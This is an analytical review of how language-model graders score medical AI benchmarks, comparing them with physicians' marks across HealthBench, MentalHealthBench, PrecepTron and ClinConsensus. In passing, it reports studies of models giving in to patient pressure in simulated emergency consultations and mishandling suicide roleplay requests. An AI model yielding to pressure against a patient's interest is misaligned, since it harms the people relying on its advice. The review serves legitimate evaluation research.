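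OpenAI reports that in its internal testing, gains on HealthBench Professional predicted gains on held-out health evaluations much better than gains on the older versions did. A grader that marked at random could not produce this result. However, if graders from the same model family also marked the held-out evaluations, a shared bias, such as favoring a certain style of answer, could make the scores rise together. OpenAI doesn't name the held-out evaluations in the system card or report how strong the relationship was.

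GPT-5.6 Sol grades the answers on MentalHealthBench. OpenAI generated four answers per conversation from each model, so Sol had to give about 21,000 verdicts per model. The careful selection of criteria is weak evidence that those verdicts are right. As with HealthBench's consensus criteria, experts can agree on a criterion and still disagree about whether an answer meets it. For example, psychiatrists could agree that an answer should "acknowledge the person's distress" but disagree about whether one sentence of sympathy is enough.

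Outside tests of related graders have had mixed results. GPT-6.1-Sol, a later model in the same line as GPT-5.6 Sol, had the largest scoring errors of any grader in the Japanese study by Hisada and colleagues. This is a reason not to assume that a strong OpenAI model is a good grader, though it doesn't show how well GPT-5.6 Sol grades answers about mental health.

The 4.9-point difference between GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 could reflect an OpenAI grader's bias toward an OpenAI model. Flathers and colleagues found almost no such bias on HealthBench's mental-health conversations, but their OpenAI grader was the older GPT-4.1.

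*Judging the Judges* reported a larger effect. Changing the grader shifted the score of a model trained on GPT-4o's verdicts by 3.1 points relative to a rival. If GPT-6 Astra had a similar advantage on MentalHealthBench, removing it would shrink its lead over Claude to about 1.8 points. This is only a rough guide because the two benchmarks differ so much, but it suggests that the lead could remain under a neutral grader. A model from another company should grade the same answers to check this.

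### The 44 lay users

OpenAI also asked for the views of 44 adults from 16 countries who had used AI for emotional support or help with their mental health. They considered only non-acute conversations, whereas the experts' criteria also cover emergencies and other severe cases. According to Diario TI, the researchers concluded that users' opinions complement professional judgement but can't replace clinical and safety guidance.

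Deferring to experts seems right for safety. Someone who tells a chatbot that he has stopped taking lithium because he feels wonderful may appreciate an answer that congratulates him, but a psychiatrist would mark it down heavily. The case for deferring is weaker for some of the other things MentalHealthBench measures. If a woman describes an argument with her sister and finds the reply patronising, a psychologist who thinks it was empathetic is not obviously a better judge. The same goes for whether the reply respected her right to make her own decision.

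So when experts and users disagree about empathy or autonomy, the users aren't necessarily wrong. The expert may have noticed a risk, or may prefer a therapist's way of talking. For everyday conversations, a benchmark could report a user rating next to the expert score, and have only clinicians grade emergencies.

The sample is too small for firm conclusions, though. If 60% of 44 people preferred one kind of answer, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 45% to 75%. People who have turned to a chatbot for support may also like its manner more than people who never would, and teenagers might want something different from these adults.

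### One company as author, grader and competitor

OpenAI wrote both benchmarks, supplied the graders and published scores in which its own products did best. Diario TI concludes that the MentalHealthBench results should be treated as OpenAI's own evaluation, not as independent clinical validation. This conflict of interest can bias results even if nobody cheats. A company naturally tests for the qualities it has tried to build into its models, and its staff will look harder for a mistake when a score seems too low than when it seems too high.

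Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Brings Improved Health Responses To Free ChatGPT* makes a similar criticism of an earlier announcement. OpenAI had said that GPT-5.5 Instant performed comparably to its frontier reasoning models on the company's own health evaluations, and the article points out that no independent third party had verified this. In the later system cards, GPT-5.5 Instant scores 38.4 on HealthBench Professional and GPT-5.5 scores 51.8. A gap of 13 points is hard to call comparable, though the versions and settings may have changed between the announcement and the cards. The gap on the original HealthBench is smaller, at about 5 points.

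The same announcement reported that a panel of physicians rated GPT-5.5 Instant's answers above other physicians' answers on accuracy, communication and completeness. Yet the model scores below physicians on HealthBench Professional. Both results could be correct, since the panel read representative health conversations while the benchmark contains difficult questions from clinicians. But a company that runs several tests can choose which one to announce.

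OpenAI replies that its data and criteria are open. This is a strong point, because much of what is known about the faults of the original HealthBench comes from outsiders who used that access. Japanese physicians, for example, could correct its criteria because they could read them. The same access allowed NAVER to compare Claude and GPT-5.6 Sol, and allowed the MDIA project, whose team had one engineer, to try to beat OpenAI's flagship model under OpenAI's own grader.

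MDIA also shows a drawback of making the questions public. Wizwand lists four versions of the system, with scores of 52.2, 58.5, 61.7 and 62.7. Some of the improvement is probably real, but a team that keeps revising a system against the same 525 questions will also start to fit it to those questions. Any company, including OpenAI, can do this, and a reader can't tell from the final score whether it has.

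Outsiders also can't use the data to check how OpenAI chose 525 conversations out of 15,079, or to test its claim about the held-out evaluations. In September, OpenAI corrected GPT-6 Astra's HealthBench scores because its earlier runs were misconfigured. It was right to publish the correction, but a reader with only the questions and criteria would have had to rerun the whole test to notice the error.

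Flathers and colleagues note that Anthropic and Meta have also begun to report HealthBench results for their models, so OpenAI's view of a good medical answer is becoming the standard for its competitors. *Making Medical AI Benchmarks Clinically Interpretable* recommends comparing scores with the performance of human experts and publishing reproducible results for each version of the model and grader. HealthBench Professional includes the first comparison, with a physician score of 43.7. Publishing reproducible results matters more now that OpenAI has used GPT-4.1, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6 Sol as graders for three benchmarks in less than two years.

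Independent organisations can also test the models. In August 2026, Transluce, an AI research organisation, published an evaluation of 77 versions of models from several companies, based on more than 50,000 simulated conversations with users in a mental-health crisis. Newer models responded much better when the crisis was obvious, but still sometimes struggled when a user asked for a story or roleplay about suicide. None of the companies whose models were tested wrote the test, although Transluce relied on OpenAI and Anthropic for information about how people use their chatbots, and on those two companies and Google DeepMind for special access to their products.

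## PrecepTron and ClinConsensus: graders trained on physicians' marks

Most model graders are general-purpose models that receive a rubric and a prompt, but no examples of how physicians marked similar answers. Developers can fine-tune a model on such examples by collecting physicians' marks and continuing its training until it reproduces them. The idea isn't new, as 11 of the 49 healthcare studies in *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (2026) fine-tuned their graders.

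Two projects from 2026 tested the idea in detail. A team centred on Harvard Medical School built PrecepTron, a grader that can learn a task from as few as two marked cases. A team at Alibaba trained another grader on tens of thousands of marks for its Chinese benchmark, *ClinConsensus*.

### The marks in GRAND-ROUNDS

Buckley, Kanjee and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI*, introduce PrecepTron together with GRAND-ROUNDS, a dataset of 9,217 physician scores from seven studies. The answers came from 160 clinicians and nine AI models, but only 11 physicians did the scoring. Five tasks in the dataset serve to test graders:

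- *NEJM conference cases*: lists of possible diagnoses for difficult cases published in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The Bond scale runs from 0 to 5, and 5 means that the list contains the correct diagnosis.
- *Landmark cases*: diagnostic reasoning on six cases, with a 19-point rubric.
- *Grey Matters cases*: decisions about tests and treatment in five cases, with a separate rubric for each question.
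- *NEJM Healer*: consultation notes, with a 10-point rubric.
- *Emergency cases*: diagnoses for real patients at a Boston hospital, again on the Bond scale.

These rubrics award points on a scale, so a grader can be slightly or badly wrong. Buckley and colleagues count a score as agreeing with the physicians' if it is within 1 point on the Bond scale, or within 10% of the maximum on the other tasks. This is lenient on the Bond scale, where a grader that gave every answer a 4 would agree with every physician score of 3, 4 or 5. They therefore also report a quadratic-weighted kappa, a version of Cohen's kappa in which the penalty for a disagreement grows with the square of its size, so a 4-point error carries 16 times the penalty of a 1-point error.

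### Frontier models with only the rubric

Buckley and colleagues first gave three frontier models the published rubrics without any marked examples. The table shows how often each agreed with the physicians, and how often physicians agreed with each other:

| Task | GPT-5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Physicians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NEJM conference cases | 87% | 74% | 83% | 92% |
| Landmark cases | 30% | 28% | 68% | 67% |
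| Grey Matters cases | 71% | 84% | 80% | 95% |
| NEJM Healer notes | 75% | 82% | 78% | 77% |
| Emergency cases | 87% | 91% | 86% | 88% |

No model matched the physicians on all five tasks. Scores differed most on the Landmark cases, where Gemini gave the answers an average of 74% of the available points, the same as the physicians, while GPT-5 gave the same answers 59% and Claude gave them 57%.

GPT-5's harsher grading probably explains much of the low agreement on the Landmark cases. It scored almost 3 points below the physicians on average, more than the permitted difference of 1.9 points (10% of 19). It would have exceeded that limit on most answers even if it had ranked them all correctly. Adding 3 points to each of its scores might have closed much of the gap, but Buckley and colleagues don't report trying this.

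Any correction would have to be worked out separately for each task. Claude scored the conference cases 17 percentage points below the physicians and the emergency cases 4 points above them. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), a study of essay marking, also found that a model's severity varied between collections of essays. Averaging the three models' scores didn't solve the problem, because two of the three were too strict. The average agreed with the physicians on only 44% of Landmark answers.

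Favouritism doesn't seem to explain these differences. On four of the tasks, Buckley and colleagues had each model mark answers from all three models and found no systematic preference for a model's own answers. Flathers and colleagues had found the same with other models on mental-health conversations.

### How PrecepTron learns to mark

PrecepTron starts from Qwen3-32B, an open Alibaba model with 32 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). For each task, the researchers set aside 20% of the cases for training, or two cases if the task had fewer than ten, which gave 2 to 46 training cases per task. They split the data by case so that PrecepTron couldn't score well on the test by remembering what a good answer to a particular case contained.

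Each training example contains the same kinds of input the model will receive when grading, including the rubric and the answer, with the physicians' score as the correct output. When several physicians had marked an answer and settled on a common score, the researchers used that score.

Physicians gave mostly high scores on some tasks, so a model could learn to give high scores regardless of the answer. To prevent this, the researchers grouped the examples by whether their scores fell in the low, middle or high third of the scale, then repeated examples in the smaller groups. They stopped when a group matched the largest one or reached five times its original size. For example, with 60 high, 20 middle and 5 low scores, the model would train on 60 high, 60 middle and 25 low examples.

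The training itself uses low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. It leaves the original model's weights unchanged and learns a small correction to each of its large weight matrices:

adapted weights = W + s × B × A

W is the original matrix, s is a fixed scaling factor, and B and A are two thin matrices that training adjusts. PrecepTron uses a rank of 16, so B has 16 columns and A has 16 rows. If W had 5,000 rows and 5,000 columns, it would contain 25 million numbers, while B and A together would contain 160,000, or 0.64% as many. Buckley and colleagues suspect that adjusting so few numbers, and training only briefly, keeps the model from memorising its few examples or losing what it had already learned.

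Each rubric has its own correction, and the two tasks scored on the Bond scale share one, so PrecepTron is in effect four graders built on the same model. They run on a single 80-gigabyte graphics processor, so a hospital can grade answers about its patients without sending their records to another company.

### What the training improved

Agreement with the physicians rose on every task, but kappa fell on the emergency cases:

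| Task | Agreement before training | Agreement after training | Kappa before | Kappa after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NEJM conference cases | 82% | 92% | 0.55 | 0.71 |
| Landmark cases | 46% | 61% | 0.62 | 0.80 |
| Grey Matters cases | 72% | 80% | 0.75 | 0.78 |
| NEJM Healer notes | 76% | 81% | 0.54 | 0.80 |
| Emergency cases | 87% | 91% | 0.68 | 0.60 |

The gain on the Landmark cases is impressive because it came from only 93 marked answers to two cases. On three tasks, PrecepTron agreed with the physicians at least as often as they agreed with each other. On the Grey Matters cases, its agreement with the physicians was still well below their agreement with each other, at 80% against 95%.

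Agreement and kappa can move in opposite directions because kappa penalizes large errors more heavily. If training corrects ten scores that were 2 points off but makes two correct scores 5 points off, agreement rises by eight answers. The total squared error also rises, by 10, because the corrections remove 40 and the new mistakes add 50. Something like this may have happened on the emergency cases, although kappa also depends on how widely the scores are spread. Claude reached the same 91% agreement on those cases without training on physicians' marks, and its kappa was 0.77, so it was a better grader there than the trained model.

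The best frontier model equalled or beat PrecepTron's agreement on four of the five tasks, but which model was best varied across the five: Claude on three, Gemini on the Landmark cases and GPT-5 on the conference cases. A researcher with a new task can't tell which to use without some physicians' marks, and those marks could be used to train a grader. PrecepTron's main advantage is that it does fairly well on all five tasks and runs locally.

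The rebalancing mattered less than its prominence in the method suggests. Training without it worked about equally well on every task except the NEJM Healer notes, where kappa averaged 0.72 over three training runs with it and 0.51 without. Agreement on those notes hardly changed, so rebalancing seems to be an easy precaution against a failure that agreement alone wouldn't reveal. The released version's kappa of 0.80 on those notes was somewhat lucky, given the average of 0.72.

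### Putting the marks in the prompt instead

Showing a grader some marked answers in its prompt is easier than training it, but this helped on only some tasks. When Buckley and colleagues gave Qwen3-32B five examples, agreement on the NEJM Healer notes fell from 76% to 67%. They also tried GEPA, a program that writes new versions of a prompt and keeps the one whose scores come closest to the physicians'. GEPA also helped on some tasks, but it reduced agreement on the Grey Matters cases from 72% to 63%.

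The comparison covers only one model, and a stronger one might make better use of examples. However, earlier work had a similar result. *Automating Evaluation of AI Text Generation in Healthcare* trained and tested graders on seven physicians' scores for nine qualities of AI summaries of patient records. According to *Artificial Authority* (2026), a review of model graders, adding examples to the prompt made GPT-4o and other models worse at grading these summaries.

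In *Cross-paradigm audit of large language model judges for clinical text evaluation*, a study of German clinical texts, adding more detailed rules to the prompts lowered most models' agreement with experts. Replacing the expert panel with a model changed 57.2% of the rating categories.

Some grading tasks are easier. *Development and Clinical Validation of an Automated LLM Judge* describes a grader that sorted answers to patients' questions about surgery into four clearly defined categories. It agreed with physicians 93.1% of the time (kappa 0.852). A team with such a simple scheme should check whether its existing grader works before training one.

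### Five published studies marked again

Buckley and colleagues next used PrecepTron to re-mark the answers from five published studies, leaving out the cases it had trained on. The main findings held in all five. For example, GPT-4 again did well on the conference cases, and diagnoses of emergency patients again became more accurate between triage and admission. Narang (2026) describes the original emergency study, in which physicians, GPT-4 and OpenAI's o1 models all improved as they received more information.

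*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), another of the five, is a randomised trial that supplied the Landmark cases. Fifty physicians worked through up to six cases each, and half of the physicians had access to GPT-4. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, while GPT-4 on its own scored 92%. PrecepTron had trained on two of the six cases, so the result based on its grades uses only the other four.

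Results like these are easier to reproduce than individual marks because random errors average out. Even a grader that is far too strict can still score GPT-4 above the physicians if it is equally strict with both. A noisy grader would also tend to show little difference between the two groups of physicians, as the trial did. Buckley and colleagues compare only PrecepTron's scores with the original ones, so it's unclear whether an untrained grader's scores would have led to the same conclusions.

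PrecepTron was also trained on marks from the physicians who marked the original studies. The reproduction therefore suggests that it can stand in for those physicians when comparing a new model with old results. As Buckley and colleagues acknowledge, the reproduction can't show that the physicians were right.

### High marks from the first 50 tokens

An automated grader also allows experiments with more answers than physicians would ever have time to mark. Buckley and colleagues showed GPT-5 only the opening of each case, lengthened the excerpt by 10 tokens at a time, and had PrecepTron mark every answer. Fifty tokens are about 40 words, and a typical conference case has about 1,600 tokens.

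By 50 tokens, GPT-5 had earned at least 80% of the points on all four remaining Landmark cases and on four of five Grey Matters questions. On three of those questions, it needed only 10 tokens to do so. GPT-5 is unlikely to have memorized the cases, because the Landmark and Grey Matters cases had never been online and the conference cases were newer than its training data.

The design of the Landmark rubric explains much of the result. Goh and colleagues designed it to reward the quality of the reasoning, with only 2 of the 19 points for the final diagnosis and no penalty for sound reasoning from a wrong one. An answer with the wrong final diagnosis can therefore still earn 17 points, or 89%. In one case, GPT-5 was told only that a 63-year-old woman felt increasingly tired and "just" not normal. It suggested an underactive thyroid, iron deficiency and depression. She had pernicious anaemia,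 which is caused by a lack of vitamin B12, but the answer still earned at least 80%.

This rubric made sense for the original trial, in which every physician had read the whole case. It is less suited to showing whether a model has used the details of a case, because general knowledge about tired patients earns most of the points. The Grey Matters questions have a similar weakness. One asks whether to drain fluid from a patient's abdomen and chest, and a model can answer sensibly after reading only that she is 50 and has cirrhosis.

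On the conference cases, GPT-5's result depends heavily on how many guesses count. It named the correct diagnosis within 50 tokens in 42% of cases when it could list ten possibilities, but in only 14% with three and 12% with one. Ten guesses is a generous allowance, because the opening sentence has already mentioned the patient's age and main symptom.

Some of the high marks may also be PrecepTron's mistakes. It was trained on answers from people and models that had seen full cases, but here it marked answers based on only a sentence or two of each case. One conference case began with a 70-year-old woman who had a racing heart. GPT-5 listed three explanations for an abnormal heart rhythm, and PrecepTron gave it full marks. The correct diagnosis was a hole between her oesophagus and the sac around her heart, a complication of an earlier heart procedure. Buckley and colleagues call this a borderline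 judgement that may reflect leniency in the physicians' marks PrecepTron was trained on, but the rubric requires the correct diagnosis, so the full marks look like a plain error.

Such errors matter most for the shortest excerpts. If a grader wrongly passes 5% of failed answers, it adds about 2 false successes when 60 of 100 answers are correct. When only 5 are correct, it adds almost 5, so about half of the apparent successes are false. Physicians could check how much of the result is real by marking a random sample of answers to the short excerpts.

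Another study that released cases in stages reached a much more negative conclusion. Technology Networks' *AI Remains Lacking in Clinical Reasoning Abilities* reports that medical students assessed 21 models on 29 cases, and that every model failed to give an appropriate list of possible diagnoses more than 80% of the time. The two studies used different cases and models, but the marking rule could explain much of the difference in results. Under the three-guess rule, GPT-5 also failed 86% of the time at 50 tokens.

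Buckley and colleagues recommend giving a model information gradually and awarding credit when it revises its answer for good reasons. This would test things the current rubrics miss, such as whether a model that first suggested depression drops that diagnosis after receiving the blood results.

### ClinConsensus and its two groups of physicians

PrecepTron's tests involve graded scores from a small circle of physicians. *ClinConsensus* offers a much larger test with yes-or-no criteria. The benchmark has 2,500 cases in Chinese, each with 30 criteria of equal weight and no penalties. An answer earns nothing until it meets 10 of them, and from there:

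score = (criteria met − 9) ÷ 21

Meeting 10 criteria therefore gives 4.8%, and meeting 15 gives 28.6%. The threshold comes from physicians' own answers to 285 cases, which met an average of 10.19 criteria when other physicians marked them.

To test graders, the Alibaba team had two groups of physicians mark the same answers. One had 90 physicians, mostly residents still in specialist training, and the other had 45 more senior ones. The comparison covers 11 models, 250 cases and 30 criteria, or 82,500 decisions. The groups' macro F1 with each other averaged 0.772, but it varied with the model that had written the answers:

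| Model | Macro F1 between groups | Markers in junior group | Markers in senior group |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.837 | 16 | 31 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.812 | 8 | 21 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0.803 | 9 | 25 |
| Baichuan M3 | 0.791 | 15 | 26 |
| GLM-5 | 0.783 | 10 | 5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.766 | 10 | 4 |
| Doubao 2.0 Pro | 0.762 | 10 | 5 |
| Qwen3-Max | 0.760 | 11 | 12 |
| Qwen3.5 Plus | 0.754 | 17 | 7 |
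| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.715 | 16 | 9 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.706 | 12 | 5 |

The team attributes this to some answers leaving important points implicit. In one case, a patient with diabetes and high blood pressure had chest tightness and had nearly fainted. Claude identified the warning signs but gave mostly general advice. The groups' macro F1 was only 0.253 on its answer, compared with 0.921 on Grok's answer to the same case. Many of the disputed criteria required specifics, such as when to seek emergency care.

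A macro F1 of 0.253 is lower than two people would typically get by tossing coins. One marker probably accepted general advice throughout while the other consistently required specifics, since misreading a few criteria wouldn't produce a score this low.

The differences between models may also reflect how many physicians marked each one, shown in the last column of the table. The four models with the highest agreement each had at least 21 markers in the senior group, and none of the other seven had more than 12. Only five senior physicians made the 7,500 decisions on Kimi's answers, about 1,500 each, so one person's habits could have had a large effect. Claude's answers may be harder to mark, but the data can't separate that from the effect of who marked them. Having the same physicians mark every model's answers would separate the two.

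### A trained grader against GPT-5.1

The team trained Qwen3-8B, a small Alibaba model, on 52,209 physician decisions about answers from 12 other models. Unlike PrecepTron's developers, it adjusted all of the model's weights. It then compared the trained grader with GPT-5.1 and with the original Qwen3-8B on the 82,500 decisions:

| Grader | Macro F1 with junior group | Macro F1 with senior group | Average |
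|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 0.779 | 0.738 | 0.759 |
| Qwen3-8B before training | 0.782 | 0.771 | 0.777 |
| Qwen3-8B after training | 0.844 | 0.808 | 0.826 |

The trained grader beat GPT-5.1 by 0.067. Qwen3-8B was already ahead by 0.018 before training, so training on the physicians' marks added the other 0.049. The trained grader also agreed with each group more than the groups agreed with each other. Physicians' own inconsistencies limit how well they can agree, as the HealthBench data showed, so this doesn't make the grader better than a physician.

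GPT-5.1 did worst mainly because it was strict. It marked 36.9% of the criteria as met, while the two groups marked 51.0% and 54.3%. *MAM-AI* (2026), a paper about a medical assistant for nurses and midwives in Zanzibar, similarly found that across 6,853 HealthBench judgements, GPT-5 marked criteria as met nearly 19 percentage points less often than physicians did.

A grader's strictness has a large effect on a score with a threshold. At GPT-5.1's rate, an answer is credited with about 11 criteria, which scores 9.5%. At the senior group's rate, it is credited with about 16, which scores 33.3%. The threshold came from physicians' marks, but GPT-5.1 marks the models, so the models' answers are marked more strictly than the physicians' were.

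The team nevertheless kept GPT-5.1 as the main grader for its benchmark, partly because it hadn't been trained on the team's own physicians' marks. When models were ranked by share of criteria met on the full benchmark, the two graders put about 10 of the 55 pairs of models in opposite orders (Kendall's tau 0.636). GPT-5.2 came first under both, but Alibaba's Qwen3.5 Plus entered the top three only under the trained grader. The trained grader may have corrected a mistake by GPT-5.1, or it may favour Qwen answers because it is itself a Qwen model. Using an outside grader at least protects Alibaba from suspicion of favouritism.

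The grader's macro F1 could also be lower on new cases. The 12 models in the training data and the 11 in the test had answered the same 250 cases. The test answers were new to the grader, but its training data probably included many of the same cases and criteria, along with physicians' verdicts on other answers.

Singh, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, give some reason to expect this. They trained graders to pick the correct answer from a pair, using questions in mathematics and other academic subjects. All the graders did somewhat worse on questions they hadn't trained on. On the mathematics questions, graders trained on answers from weak models also did worse on answers from stronger ones, and retraining on newer answers helped. A hospital that trains a grader on today's answers may therefore need new marks from its physicians when the models change.

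### Learning one panel's habits

A grader trained on physicians' marks learns their mistakes along with their good judgments. If the physicians tend to overlook a missing warning about drug interactions, the grader will learn to overlook it too, and its measured agreement with them will still be high. Buckley and colleagues acknowledge that PrecepTron inherits the preferences and biases of its panel.

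Medical examiners have known about one such habit for a century. They call strict examiners "hawks" and lenient ones "doves". *Assessment of examiner leniency and stringency ('hawk-dove effect')* (McManus, Thompson and Mollon, 2006) analysed 142,030 marks from 1,259 examiners in a British exam for physicians. *Inter-rater reliability in clinical assessments* reports that differences in strictness explained 12% of the variation in that exam and 44% in a communication-skills exam. In HealthBench, which uses yes-or-no verdicts, the physician accounted for only 2.4%. The settings differ too much for a direct comparison, but a marker's strictness may affect scores more when rubrics have graded points, like those in GRAND-ROUNDS.

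Leniency matters most when someone reads the score as a measure of safety, or when the panel is lenient only towards certain answers. To check for one such bias, Buckley and colleagues retrained the Landmark grader without any AI-written answers and found no sign that PrecepTron had simply learned to reward an AI style. This result doesn't rule out a preference that the physicians themselves held.

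The panel behind PrecepTron also overlaps with the team that built it. Three physicians did most of the marking for the Landmark trial, and one of them, Adam Rodman, is a senior author of the PrecepTron paper. All three are experienced judges of clinical reasoning, but a family doctor in a rural clinic might value different things.

The *ClinConsensus* results partly test how much of a grader's improvement is specific to the panel it learned from. Training raised macro F1 by 0.062 against the junior group's marks and by 0.037 against the senior group's. The paper describes the training data only as physicians' marks, which could have come from one group or both. If they all came from the junior group, more than half of the improvement carried over to physicians the grader had never learned from, and the rest might reflect the junior group's habits. If both groups contributed, the results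 are weak evidence about whether the training would carry over to a new panel.

Buckley and colleagues reply that a team could have specialists rather than generalists, or local physicians rather than American ones, mark a small set of answers, then train a new grader and see whether the conclusions change. This is a good answer to the complaint that a trained grader locks in one view, since paying a new panel to mark thousands of answers is rarely affordable. Their protocol suggests starting with 50 to 100 marked answers. If each answer took 10 minutes, roughly what physicians needed per summary in the study that *Artificial Authority* describes, two physicians could each mark 93 answers in about 31 hours of combined work.

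Buckley and colleagues propose the swap but don't test it. The Alibaba team could test it with the marks it already has, by training a separate grader on each group's marks and checking whether each grader agrees better with its own group on new cases. If the two graders ranked the models differently, readers would learn how much a published ranking depends on who did the marking, though not which group was right.

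A small training set may also miss judgements that a new panel could add. For example, a kidney specialist might mark down any answer that suggests ibuprofen to a patient with failing kidneys. If neither of the two training cases involves such a patient, the new grader has no example of that judgement to learn from.

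## Completeness, reasoning and empathy: where model graders and clinicians part

The kidney specialist who marks down ibuprofen could state her objection in one sentence, and any grader could then check for it. Other clinical judgements are harder to write down. A psychiatrist may find a reply cold but be unable to say what phrase is missing. An obstetrician may see that an answer gives nine sensible warnings but omits the one that matters most for this patient. Taste here means judgement that an expert can exercise but has not put into checkable criteria, or cannot. Better criteria can help only with judgements that someone can write down.

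Grading completeness takes a lot of judgment. Physicians agree that an answer shouldn't leave out anything important, but no general rule can list what is important for every question. Patients can't easily spot an omission, because an answer that explains a drug's benefits but omits a dangerous interaction reads as smoothly as a complete one.

### Telling complete answers from incomplete ones

*Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (DeLucia, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether model graders could identify the incomplete answers in a set of 1,821. The set included 540 answers from MedExpert, a dataset of five models' answers to 108 questions about young adults' mental health and prenatal care. Clinicians listed what each answer left out and rated the possible harm from mild to life-threatening. Answers with only mild omissions counted as complete, and 34% were incomplete.

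The other 1,281 answers were the "ideal" ones that HealthBench supplies for questions from lay users. GPT-4.1 checked them against the physicians' completeness criteria, and an answer counted as incomplete if it met fewer than 75% of them. By that standard, 77% were incomplete. Only the MedExpert results compare graders with clinicians' own verdicts, because the HealthBench verdicts came from another model applying criteria written by physicians.

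The graders were GPT-5 Mini, Llama 3.3-70B and OpenBioLLM-70B, a version of Llama with extra medical training. Each used a 3-point scale for missing content, a 5-point scale for potential harm, and a checklist of yes-or-no criteria specific to each question. Physicians wrote the checklists for HealthBench, while the models had to write their own for MedExpert.

DeLucia and colleagues measured success by the area under the curve (AUC). This is the probability that a grader scores a random complete answer above a random incomplete one, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The table shows the range across the three graders:

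| Marking method | AUC on MedExpert | AUC on HealthBench |
|---|---|---|
| 3-point scale | 0.50–0.55 | 0.50–0.64 |
| 3-point scale, with marked examples | 0.52–0.56 | 0.54–0.63 |
| 5-point scale | 0.50–0.56 | 0.53–0.66 |
| 5-point scale, with marked examples | 0.49–0.55 | 0.59–0.64 |
| Checklist | 0.50–0.51 | 0.85–0.93 |

No grader matched clinicians' own verdicts much better than guessing would. A hospital couldn't use one even as a rough filter, because clinicians would still have to read at least 90% of all the answers to catch 90% of the incomplete ones, about as many as if they picked answers at random.

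DeLucia and colleagues set aside the high checklist figures on HealthBench as circular, because GPT-4.1 had used the same criteria to produce the reference verdicts. They are right that these figures don't show agreement with clinicians. Still, in the last row, the graders nearly reproduced GPT-4.1's verdicts when given the physicians' list, but did only about as well as chance with model-written lists. The two datasets differ in other ways, so this isn't a clean experiment, but it suggests that the hard part is knowing what belongs on the list.

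### Different reasons for the same verdict

Most benchmarks would count it as agreement when a grader and the reference both call an answer incomplete. DeLucia and colleagues also compared the omissions behind the two verdicts. For one answer about lifting weights during pregnancy, the clinician objected that it didn't warn against weights that could drop on the abdomen. The grader's verdict was based on different omissions: the answer didn't say when to stop exercising or mention conditions such as pre-eclampsia.

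The grader and clinicians both judged an answer incomplete in 8,725 cases. They identified the same main omission in only 24.6% of these cases. Their reasons overlapped in part in 45.2% and had nothing in common in 30.2%. A developer who used the grader's comments to improve the pregnancy answer would add a paragraph on pre-eclampsia and leave out the falling weights.

These percentages are rough. GPT-5 Mini, one of the three graders, also made the comparisons, guided by some hand-marked examples. The paper says it excluded the circular checklist results from this analysis, but its counts add up to 27,135 comparisons, more than the maximum of 23,472 possible without them. If those results are in the total, the true overlap is probably lower, because the graders that produced them were working from the physicians' own list.

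A more serious gap is that the paper doesn't compare one clinician's reasons with another's. A second obstetrician might also have named a different omission, since clinicians who wrote rubrics for the same clinical notes often ranked those notes differently. So although the 24.6% shows that matching verdicts are weak evidence of matching judgement, it doesn't show that a model is worse than a colleague at guessing a clinician's reasons.

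Disagreements between the model graders and clinicians suggest that the graders have trouble judging which omissions are important. When a grader wrongly called an answer incomplete, the cause was usually a gap that the clinician considered non-essential (50% to 81% of cases, depending on the marking method). When it wrongly called an answer complete, its output usually gave no sign that it had detected the omission (49% to 77%).

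Giving the grader marked examples and an instruction to search for missing information changed the kinds of errors it made but did not eliminate them. On the 3-point scale, the share of misses in which the grader failed to identify the omission fell from 77.0% to 49.9%. The share in which it identified the omission but classed it as minor rose by almost the same amount, 27.3 percentage points.

### Clinicians' ratings in Rwanda and elsewhere

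The graders in DeLucia's study are fairly old or small, and completeness is only one quality of an answer. *Human evaluators vs. LLM-as-a-Judge* (Williams and colleagues, 2026) compared five model graders with clinicians in Rwanda on eleven criteria. The graders' ratings were equivalent to the clinicians' on fewer than half of the criteria.

The model graders failed most clearly on demographic bias. Clinicians found some in the answers, but all five graders found none. As a hypothetical example, a doctor in a rural district might think the advice to "drive to the nearest hospital" was written for patients elsewhere, even though nothing in it is medically wrong. Missing the same problems may help explain why Williams and colleagues found that the models agreed with each other more than the clinicians did.

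The clinicians had a bias toward answers written by people, and the models had a bias toward long answers. The models also did worse and cost more to run when grading in Kinyarwanda instead of English, but they were still far cheaper than doctors. In another Rwandan study, *Large language models for frontline healthcare support in low-resource settings*, researchers paid six senior clinicians about $9.17 for each question-answer pair they evaluated. At that rate, evaluating each of the study's 506 pairs once would cost about $4,600.

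Bokov, Panin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Consilium*, cite a study by Shi and colleagues of real, anonymised cases from several medical centres. Ratings from more than 400 physicians differed substantially from those of AI evaluators on matched cases. With that many physicians, a few strict or eccentric markers can't explain the difference.

### Deciding what is "appropriate"

Model graders agree more closely with physicians when a criterion describes something they can observe. *SycoEval-EM* (2026) tests whether models in simulated emergency consultations give in to pressure from patients. Two physicians and a panel of three model graders labelled the same 95 conversations. The panel's kappa with the two physicians was 0.957 and 0.936 on whether the model had given in, but 0.874 and 0.771 on whether it had refused appropriately. The panel judged that the model had refused appropriately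 in 55.8% of the conversations, compared with 49.5% and 44.2% for the two physicians.

A comparison of AI advice on juvenile arthritis, *An LLM-based decision aid for collaborative decision-making in juvenile idiopathic arthritis*, had a similar result. On a 3-point scale, the model grader scored factual consistency only 0.1 points above the rheumatologists' average, but treatment appropriateness 0.5 points above it. The comparison covered ten cases, so it is only weak evidence.

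*Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026) examined whether answers expressed appropriate uncertainty when the user had left out something important. Four model graders and several human raters judged 50 answers. Compared with the stricter of two independent clinicians, the models made 54 lenient errors and 11 strict ones. GPT-5.5 was the most one-sided, with 16 lenient errors and one strict one. These are recent, capable models, so leniency isn't confined to older graders.

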